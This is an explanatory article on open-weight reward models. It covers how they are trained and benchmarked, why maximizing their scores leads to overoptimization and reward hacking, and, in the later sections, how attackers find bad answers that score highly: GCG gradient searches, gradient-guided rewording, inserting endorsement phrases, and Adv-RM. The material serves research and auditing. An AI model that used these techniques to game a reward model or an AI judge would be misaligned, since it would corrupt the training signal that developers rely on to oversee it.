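# Publicly released reward models: adversarial attacks, misuse and outside auditing

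## What is a reward model, and which ones are public?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that answer. AI developers use reward models to train language models, the networks behind chatbots. Training involves far more answers than people could judge, so the reward model scores them instead, and training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers.

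Companies keep most reward models private, but some are open-weight. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights so that anyone can run and modify it. Researchers can then directly examine what the model would reward in training. Others can use it to search for bad answers that it scores highly, or to steer their own language models.

### From human comparisons to a score

OpenAI developed the standard method for training reward models on text between 2019 and 2022. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed paid labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. Each comparison produced a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with the better one labeled. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human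 feedback*, collected pairs faster by having labelers rank four to nine answers at a time, since a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

The reward model itself starts life as a language model, its base model. Developers remove the last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the whole network with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

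P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the gap is 2, and the predicted probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the labeler picked A and 2.13 if the labeler picked B. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs, so confident mistakes change the weights the most.

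People disagree, which limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Their reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% accurate for other labelers.

Some reward models are trained on ratings instead of pairwise comparisons. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes one trained to predict human ratings of five attributes (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity). A weighted sum can combine the predicted ratings into one score. NVIDIA reported that this approach was better than pairwise training at distinguishing helpful answers from merely long ones.

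### What a score does and does not mean

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 3 and 1 make the same prediction as scores of −7 and −9. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) state formally that a reward model fits the preference data equally well if all its scores are shifted by any amount C(x) that depends only on the prompt x.

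If a reward model gives a 3 to an answer about cooking and a 1 to an answer about law, that does not show that the cooking answer is better. The scores of two different reward models can't be compared directly either. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median score. For the median to be meaningful, they first had to change the training loss so that the scores in each pair of answers summed to roughly zero.

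Developers usually fix the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. An earlier OpenAI paper, Ziegler and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), also rescaled the scores to a variance of 1, after which a gap of 2 no longer means an 88% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single score is not a probability, and that a safety filter that needs a probability must add a separate calibration step. For the same reason, readers can't interpret a report that a nonsense answer "scored 12" unless they know how the same model scores ordinary answers to the same prompt.

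Scores from models that predict ratings, like NVIDIA's, have no arbitrary offset because the rating scale fixes them. Scores from two such models can be meaningfully compared only if both models use the same scale.

### How scores shape a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model under training, known as the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to raise the scores. The objective is to maximize the average of

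r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives it, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the policy gave it before this training began, and β is a number that the developer picks. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, it has two jobs: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the sort that the reward model saw in its own training.

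The penalty can be quite mild. With β at 0.05, a value from published experiments, an answer that the policy now writes ten times as often as before loses about 0.12 points, so a two-point gain in score would far outweigh the penalty.

The objective has an exact solution, which is the starting point of *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). The ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 2, the ideal policy produces the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 55 times as often at β = 0.5. The offset C(x) cancels here too, so it doesn't affect the ideal policy. Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to build DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. A developer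 who uses only DPO has no separate reward model to publish.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Generating the answers takes n times as much computation. The outputs stay fairly close to the original model's, with a KL divergence of at most log n − (n−1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, also samples several answers to each prompt, and it rewards each one according to how far its score is above or below the group's average.

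### What "public" can cover

A developer can publish a reward model's weights, preference data, training code, or any combination of these, under a licence that may or may not allow commercial use and modified versions. For its 2019 paper, OpenAI released training code and human labels, which others could use to build a reward model. NVIDIA published the weights, data and code for its 2024 model. The licence allows commercial use and derivative models, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* catalogue entry. The Chinese developer Skywork released the weights of its 2025 series but not the preference data.

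An outsider's options depend on their level of access. Someone with the weights can score as many answers as their hardware allows without anyone monitoring them, compute gradients, which show how to change an input to raise its score, and retrain the model.

A hosted service gives users score-only access. They submit an answer and receive a score, as with the endpoint for NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward*. This is enough for RLHF and best-of-n, since neither uses the reward model's gradients, but the host can log or limit queries, or shut the service down. NVIDIA also offers this model as a download, so its users aren't restricted to the hosted service. Without any access to a reward model, outsiders can only study the finished language model and guess at the reward used to train it.

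Larger reward models also need more powerful hardware. NVIDIA designed its 340-billion-parameter models to fit on a server with eight high-end H100 processors, but they fit only at reduced numerical precision. An 8-billion-parameter reward model runs on a single gaming graphics card.

### How RewardBench ranks them

Reward models had no common benchmark until 2024, when Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues published *RewardBench*, with a public leaderboard run by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The test items cover chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, and each has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher (Ai2, *RewardBench* announcement), so random guessing would score about 50%.

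Top models soon neared full marks on the first RewardBench, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *RewardBench 2*. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. For most items the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The six domains are factuality, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, obeying precise instructions ("Answer without the letter u") and ties. The ties domain contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. Models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the first version.

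A reward model's benchmark rank predicts its usefulness well for best-of-n sampling but less reliably for RLHF. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers on a range of standard tests, and the correlation between benchmark score and results was 0.87. In 17 PPO runs, very poor reward models gave poor results, but all the decent ones ended up at about the same level. Reward models built from a different line of base models than the policy did markedly worse, including some near the top of the ranking. Frick, Li and colleagues had already found, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), that among the best models on the first RewardBench, higher scores went with worse RLHF outcomes.

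Developers may also train reward models to score well on public benchmarks. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, tested a Skywork model that had beaten its rivals on every benchmark used to evaluate it. Some questions in JudgeBench, another public benchmark, end with a needless instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. When Wang removed that instruction and the repeated letters, which should have made no difference, the Skywork model's score fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four sibling models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. That points to overfitting, but the sample was only 154 questions, Wang calls the evidence indirect, and Wang has worked on NVIDIA's competing reward models. Nobody outside Skywork can settle the question because the training data is private.

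Neither version of RewardBench includes answers built by searching for a particular reward model's errors, and top-ranked models can still score such answers wrongly.

### The public models

The volunteer project OpenAssistant and the Starling team at Berkeley published some of the early general-purpose reward models. Starling-RM-34B ranked first on RewardBench when the benchmark opened in March 2024, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward took first place that June with a score of 92.0%. Skywork's models have held top positions since late 2024.

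Malik and colleagues' published RewardBench 2 ranking, which includes models from July 2025, puts Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B first with 84.1%, though it scores only 66.3% on precise instructions. It ranks above much larger general language models prompted to act as judges, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. The model that failed Wang's test is a version of the Skywork model trained on more data; the top-ranked version lost only 4.6 points on that test. The online leaderboard accepts new entries, so the order in late 2026 may differ.

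| Reward model | Developer | Public by | Base model | Notable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary reward model | OpenAI | September 2020 | GPT-3-style network | Came with 64,832 human comparisons |
| Starling-RM-34B | Starling team, Berkeley | March 2024 | Yi-Chat | First on RewardBench at launch |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | NVIDIA | June 2024 | Nemotron-4-340B-Base | Weights, data and code all public |
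| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Skywork | Late 2024 | Gemma 2 | 75.8% on RewardBench 2 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | NVIDIA | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Download and hosted endpoint |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Ai2 | 2025 | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 76.1% on RewardBench 2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork | July 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% on RewardBench 2; data private |

Most of these developers did not make their own base models. For all ten reward models that Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) picked from the leaderboard in January 2025 for *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, smaller groups added preference training to a model from Meta's Llama 3 family or Google's Gemma 2. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the choice of base model also affects which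 values a reward model favours.

### Have the large labs released theirs?

Christian, Kirk and colleagues also wrote in their 2025 paper that "no major industry or nonprofit lab has openly released a reward model". This was already out of date, since the repository for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* dates from 13 June 2024, seven months before the researchers took their snapshot of the leaderboard. NVIDIA used this reward model to train its own assistant, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, and published the two together. By October 2024 it had released a second reward model, with 70 billion parameters.

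Even earlier, in September 2020, OpenAI made a smaller release, the code for *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), with commands that load a trained reward model and write out its scores for a set of summaries. In the accompanying *Model Card*, OpenAI explicitly promises weights only for the summarizing policy, but the scoring commands also need the reward model's weights. Outside researchers Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used the release to compare their own summarizers with OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter policy. The reward model scored summaries of Reddit posts, not the behavior of a general assistant. When InstructGPT followed in 2022, OpenAI released samples of its output.

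By early 2025, Meta, Google and Mistral had published the weights of popular language models, but not the reward models used to help train them. There is no known release of the reward models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

NVIDIA said it published its reward model to support language-model development in the wider community, and that it expected others to use the model to filter machine-written training data. It also said it did not intend its models to be used to generate toxic or harmful content. OpenAI released its comparison data "for further research". Companies that keep their reward models private have said much less about why. Wang suggests that developers who publish weights but withhold their data do so for business reasons.

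## Why does maximizing a reward model's score produce bad text?

A reward model's score is an estimate of quality, and some answers score higher than they deserve. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both favour high-scoring answers, including overrated ones as well as good ones. The text improves at first, but after a certain point it gets worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization.

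This failure is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart for his 1975 work on British monetary policy.

### Selecting on the score selects on the error

A reward model's score is U = V + X, where V is the answer's true quality and X is the model's error. Suppose the error is unrelated to quality, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a language model writes 16 answers and the user keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 2.5 on average. Only half of it, about 1.25, is quality, and the rest is error that happened to raise the score.

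Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for independent, normally distributed quality and error. Among answers that score u, the average quality is

mean(V) + (u − mean(U)) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The fraction at the end is always positive, so noise of this kind can't make the text worse. A higher score still means better text on average, though the improvement is smaller than the score suggests.

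Quality falls only if the reward model's errors are larger on the unusual answers that optimization leads to. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. That works for answers of ordinary length, but a policy trained to maximize the score will go on to write answers far longer than any in the data, where extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had seen trained policies give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

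A 2018 taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant calls the noise effect regressional Goodhart and the breakdown on unusual inputs extremal Goodhart.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of answers, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and defined its score as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Of these pairs, 90,000 were used to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the rest were kept for testing. The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

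One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, though, and the proxy's highest-scoring answer out of 30,000, which was about potholes, had a gold score of 0.55.

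That last number also shows a weakness of the design, since the gold model scored a pothole above the right answer. The gold model makes errors, so a policy that scores well on it might not satisfy people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble people.

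### The distance a policy has moved

Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. For best-of-n, a short calculation gives the divergence. Rank all the answers that the policy might write by score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall at any rank, while the best of n falls at rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the result is the formula given earlier:

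KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms), grows slowly with n, from 1.84 for n = 16 to 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

The formula assumes that no two answers are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. For example, if a policy nearly always gives the same answer to a factual question, sampling 1,000 times hardly changes the output. Repeats are rare among long, free-form answers, so the gap between the bound and the true value should be small.

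### Where the curves peak

The average gold score R, measured from the original policy's average, followed two simple curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b (α and β in the paper) come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the errors offset that gain.

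Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope for best-of-n is a − 2b·d, which is zero at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning it is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. Substituting these distances into the curves gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b · exp(a/b − 1) |
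| Gold score is back at its starting level | at 2 times the peak distance | at about 2.7 times the peak distance |

A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

If a = 1 and b = 0.2 in the best-of-n curve, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats. Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, while best-of-16 already scores 0.99. A developer would therefore need nearly 90 times as many samples to raise the score from 0.99 to 1.25, and any sampling beyond that would lower quality.

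Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that it still fitted. The curve for reinforcement learning is less well supported. They chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, but its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training.

Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in both. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

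### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were more robust to optimization. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size, while b fell as the proxy grew. The peak is at exp(a/b − 1), so even a modest fall in b moves it much further out. Most of today's public reward models are larger than any of these proxies, so the paper is a better guide to the shape of their curves than to where they peak.

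More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that threshold, all the proxies improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster, though the researchers found no simple formula linking a and b to the amount of data. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

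A larger policy did not exploit the reward model any faster. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The comparison covers only two sizes, and neither policy was capable enough to manipulate its reward model on purpose. Gao and colleagues caution that their curves may not hold for policies that can.

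The KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given distance from the initial policy, but it did not measurably raise the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping the training early. The researchers note that this result may depend on their training settings, and they ran most of their experiments without the penalty.

Retraining the reward model during optimization should help more. If developers collect fresh labels and train a new reward model at each of k stages, the fitted curve predicts an extra b·d·log k of gold score, assuming the coefficients stay the same across stages. Gao and colleagues did not test this. Someone who downloads a public reward model and uses it unchanged gets none of this benefit, because the reward model is never trained on the new policy's answers.

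### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds overoptimization in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. With quality judged by GPT-4, Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well, and it has the same shape as their best-of-n curve. The rise and fall in quality is therefore well supported, but the results give little reason to prefer a formula with a logarithm.

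Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing formula for data. They prove, in a simplified model with normally distributed quality, that no method can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. At first K is the smaller term and the limit rises with √K, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Once K passes the logarithm of the amount of data, moving further can't help, because the comparisons don't hold enough information to pick out better answers.

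To test this, Aouad and colleagues used one of NVIDIA's public 70-billion-parameter reward models as the gold model and trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The best gold score each proxy could achieve grew in line with √(log M), with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels were free of noise. Returns therefore diminish steeply, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted equally well. The researchers selected and reweighted existing samples rather than training policies. Their formula predicts the peak gold score but doesn't cover how fast the score falls after that peak.

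In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing, with language models as judges. They rated each policy's stories on the Elo scale used in chess, with a larger judge as the gold standard. Training a 4-billion-parameter judge to reason before giving its verdict raised its agreement with the gold judge from 60.0% to 83.2% on a fixed set of stories. The policy trained with this judge rose to a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By that stage, a policy trained with the original, much less accurate judge was rated 542. Higher accuracy on the fixed set helped the policy reach a higher peak but did not prevent the fall.

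### When a KL penalty protects

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a KL penalty can limit the damage from a reward model's errors depends on how common extreme errors are.

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Formally, if X is the error, e^(ct) · P(X > t) grows without limit for every c > 0. For example, a distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls like 1/t³. The normal distribution is light-tailed because large errors become rare much faster.

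Kwa and colleagues' first theorem says that if the original policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some other policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The proof gives a recipe. Leave the policy almost unchanged, but raise the total probability of answers that score above t to 1/t. These answers add at least about one point to the average score, and the cost in KL divergence is roughly

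(1/t) · log[(1/t) / P(U > t)].

A policy can raise its average U by one point by occasionally producing outputs with U around t. If P(U > t) is 1/t³, this requires a KL divergence from the original policy of about 0.014 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.00003 nats at t = 1,000,000, so the divergence shrinks as t grows. If P(U > t) falls like e^(−t), the divergence is always about 1 nat. With a normal distribution, it rises with t, to around 500 nats at t = 1,000.

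A second theorem shows that a light-tailed quantity can't rise much when the KL divergence from the original policy is small. So if true quality is light-tailed and the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get enormous scores with almost no KL divergence, yet their answers are no better than the original policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. No setting of the KL penalty rules these policies out, because they incur almost no penalty. But the proof only establishes that they exist, and training might not find them.

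If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the average quality of the best policy under the objective rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty, as long as quality itself has no ceiling.

Whether a reward model's errors are independent of quality matters as much as how heavy their tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model makes errors only on middling answers, those with quality between −1 and 1. These errors are also normally distributed, but with a larger spread than quality, so very high scores come almost entirely from overrated middling answers. They say that average quality tends to 0 as the score rises. It actually tends to 1, the top of the middling range, but either way, pushing the score higher doesn't lead to excellent answers.

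Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments even though public reward models appear to have light tails. They don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

To demonstrate catastrophic Goodhart, researchers added an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a small reward model's score. They then ran PPO with a KL penalty that adjusted automatically to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the policy wrote reasonable text with too many "the"s. Later it wrote almost nothing but "the", and the reward passed one billion. Capping the reward, as some developers do, would have prevented this.

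### The tails of two public reward models

Kwa and colleagues also measured scores from two real reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model built on Pythia. Both sets of scores were roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed. The Pythia model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Starling scored 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify because of an outlier.

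Samples rarely come from the far end of a distribution, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient. This method uses the reward model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap, changing several at a time at first and fewer later. The best string scored 2.2377 on Starling, compared with an average of about −0.33 for Llama's own texts. But Llama would almost never write this string, which has 133 tokens and a natural log probability of −1,339.70, or about −10 per token.

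Suppose that a policy behaves like Llama 99% of the time and writes this string the other 1%. Its KL divergence from Llama is about

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats,

and its average reward rises by

0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257.

The paper has a minus sign in both places where there should be a plus. As printed, its formulas give a negative divergence, which is impossible, and a gain of 0.019, but its stated results are correct.

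This is a very inefficient way to raise the score, since a policy could use the same 13.35 nats of KL divergence to restrict itself to the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary answers. On this evidence, Starling's rewards aren't heavy-tailed, because if they were, the search would have found a string with a far higher score or a far higher probability. The search was limited, though, and Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out heavier tails elsewhere.

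In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found signs of heavy tails in the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the published RewardBench 2 ranking. They agree that public reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary text. In their experiment, however, a small policy sent tokens straight to the reward model, without the prompt and without having to form readable text. As the policy learned to raise the score, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has, despite a KL penalty. An older OpenAssistant reward model, used as an outside check, gave the decoded answers better scores at first and then worse ones. A single reward model is a weak substitute for human readers, but the result suggests that the tails depend on how the inputs are chosen.

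### Trainers pay for improbable text, attackers do not

In ordinary training, two things keep the policy from producing a string like the one that scored 2.2377, and the first is the penalty. Always writing that string would raise the reward by 2.6 points, but it would incur a penalty of 1,340 nats, which at a weight of 0.05 deducts 67 points. The weight would have to be below about 0.002 for the gain to exceed the deduction.

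The second protection is sampling, which works even if the developer uses no penalty. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy writes, and best-of-n can only pick from the answers it has drawn, so neither will find a string with a probability of e^(−1,340) by chance.

Small updates can still add up to a large change in the policy. Each update starts from the policy that the last one produced, and without a penalty Gao and colleagues saw the KL divergence grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. The policy that filled its answers with "the" learned to do so because every additional "the" earned a little more reward. Training finds the reward model's errors by accident, and it is most likely to find those it can reach from ordinary text through small changes that each raise the score.

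An attacker who only wants a high score has the simpler problem of finding the answer y that maximizes r(x, y), with no second term for how likely a language model would be to write it. Given the reward model's weights, the attacker can follow its gradients directly to strings that no policy would produce, or train a policy on the score with the KL penalty switched off. Kwa and colleagues' searches took eight hours on one H100 processor.

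A reward model may give high scores to many bad answers that ordinary training rarely reaches. If developers have used it to train good policies, that is evidence about its errors near ordinary text, but very little evidence about what a deliberate search would find.

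## How are nonsense answers with high scores found?

Bad answers with very high scores are too rare to turn up by chance, so an attacker has to search for them. Published search methods differ in how much access they need. Some follow the reward model's gradients, which requires its weights. Others train a language model to write high-scoring nonsense, which requires only the reward model's scores.

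### Following the gradient, one token at a time

The best-known gradient method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They designed it to find strings that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests, but it can also search for an answer that a reward model scores highly.

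Text is awkward to optimize because it has no small changes. An attacker can make a pixel in an image slightly brighter, but can only swap one token for another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an answer of 133 tokens allows about 4.3 million single swaps, far too many to score at every step. GCG uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist:

1. Start with any string, such as a row of exclamation marks.
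2. Describe each position by a list of numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for all the others. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to all of these numbers, which takes a single backward pass through the network.
3. Predict the effect of every swap. If g(i, v) is the gradient for token v at position i, and the current token there is a, then swapping a for v should change the score by about g(i, v) − g(i, a).
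4. Shortlist the k most promising tokens at each position, try out a batch of these swaps, and run the reward model on each resulting string to get its exact score.
5. Keep the best string and return to step 2.

The prediction in step 3 is often wrong because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the input, and replacing a whole token is a large change. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) explains that the attack uses the gradient only to find candidates, then chooses among them with the exact evaluation in step 4. The paper's faster variant replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one but keeps the exact evaluation.

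A GCG search can be small. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), researchers ran GCG against a language model acting as a judge, using strings of only three tokens. They shortlisted 256 tokens per position, tested 128 swaps per step and stopped after at most 50 steps, so each attempt took at most 6,400 exact evaluations.

Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring answers on the Starling reward model using Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster variant of GCG. The search ran for 1,000 steps with a shortlist of three tokens per position. It gained about 2.6 points, which is modest for a method with full access to the weights. Anyone can repeat this kind of search, since *nanoGCG*, from the GitHub user thompsonj, includes a version of the algorithm already modified to optimize answers against a reward model.

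GCG's strings don't look like language. Perplexity, a common measure of this, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a language model would be choosing between at each position. The best Starling string has a perplexity of about 24,000 under Llama. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, GCG's strings had perplexities between 1 million and 100 million, while strings sampled from the model stayed between 1 and 100.

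### Gradients can also guide readable attacks

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search that keeps the text readable. It starts with a pair of answers that the reward model ranks correctly. The gradient shows which five tokens in each answer affect the score gap most, and GPT-4o rewords the text at those places without changing the meaning. The search repeats these steps until the worse answer scores higher, up to a limit of 15 times.

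Against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the RewardBench 2 leader, this attack reversed 41% of the correct rankings on a set of harmlessness comparisons and 63% on questions about common misconceptions. The researchers also tried a much cruder method that needs no gradients, adding a warning to the better answer ("This response may be harmful or misleading") and an endorsement to the worse one ("This response is helpful and safe"). Choosing from five such pairs of phrases, they reversed 36% of the correct rankings on the harmlessness set and 85% on the misconception questions.

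These percentages cover only the pairs that the model originally ranked correctly, which were 62% of the harmlessness pairs and 28% of the misconception pairs. The researchers also assume that the added phrases don't change human preferences, which is doubtful because a reader might reasonably trust an answer less if it ends with a statement that it is unreliable. The rewording results are better evidence of a flaw, provided that GPT-4o preserved the meaning.

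### Adv-RM: rewarding disagreement between two reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write bad answers that a target reward model scores highly. Their method, Adv-RM, doesn't use the target's gradients, but it needs scores from a second reward model. If the target gives an answer a high score and the second model gives it a very low one, the answer is probably unusual and quite likely bad.

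The attacking model earns the following reward for an answer y to a prompt x:

- R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)
- R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

Here R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. The constant C is a penalty for answers that miss the threshold. The paper lists it as −25, which would turn the penalty into a bonus, so the intended value must be 25.

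Suppose λ is 10 and the threshold is 0. An answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model gets a reward of 1 + 20 = 21. An answer that scores 2 on both, and is probably good, gets 2 − 20 = −18. An answer that scores −0.5 on the target gets −25.5, whatever the second model's score. Above the threshold, lowering the second model's score by a point adds ten times as much reward as raising the target's score by a point. Adv-RM therefore searches for terrible answers that the target rates as better than average, rather than for the highest possible score.

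The method needed both the weighting and the threshold. In a synthetic test, the full method succeeded on 93% of training prompts. With equal weights for the two reward models, the rate fell to 16%, and without the threshold it fell to zero. The full method also kept only answers on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly, and skipping that step reduced the rate to 73%.

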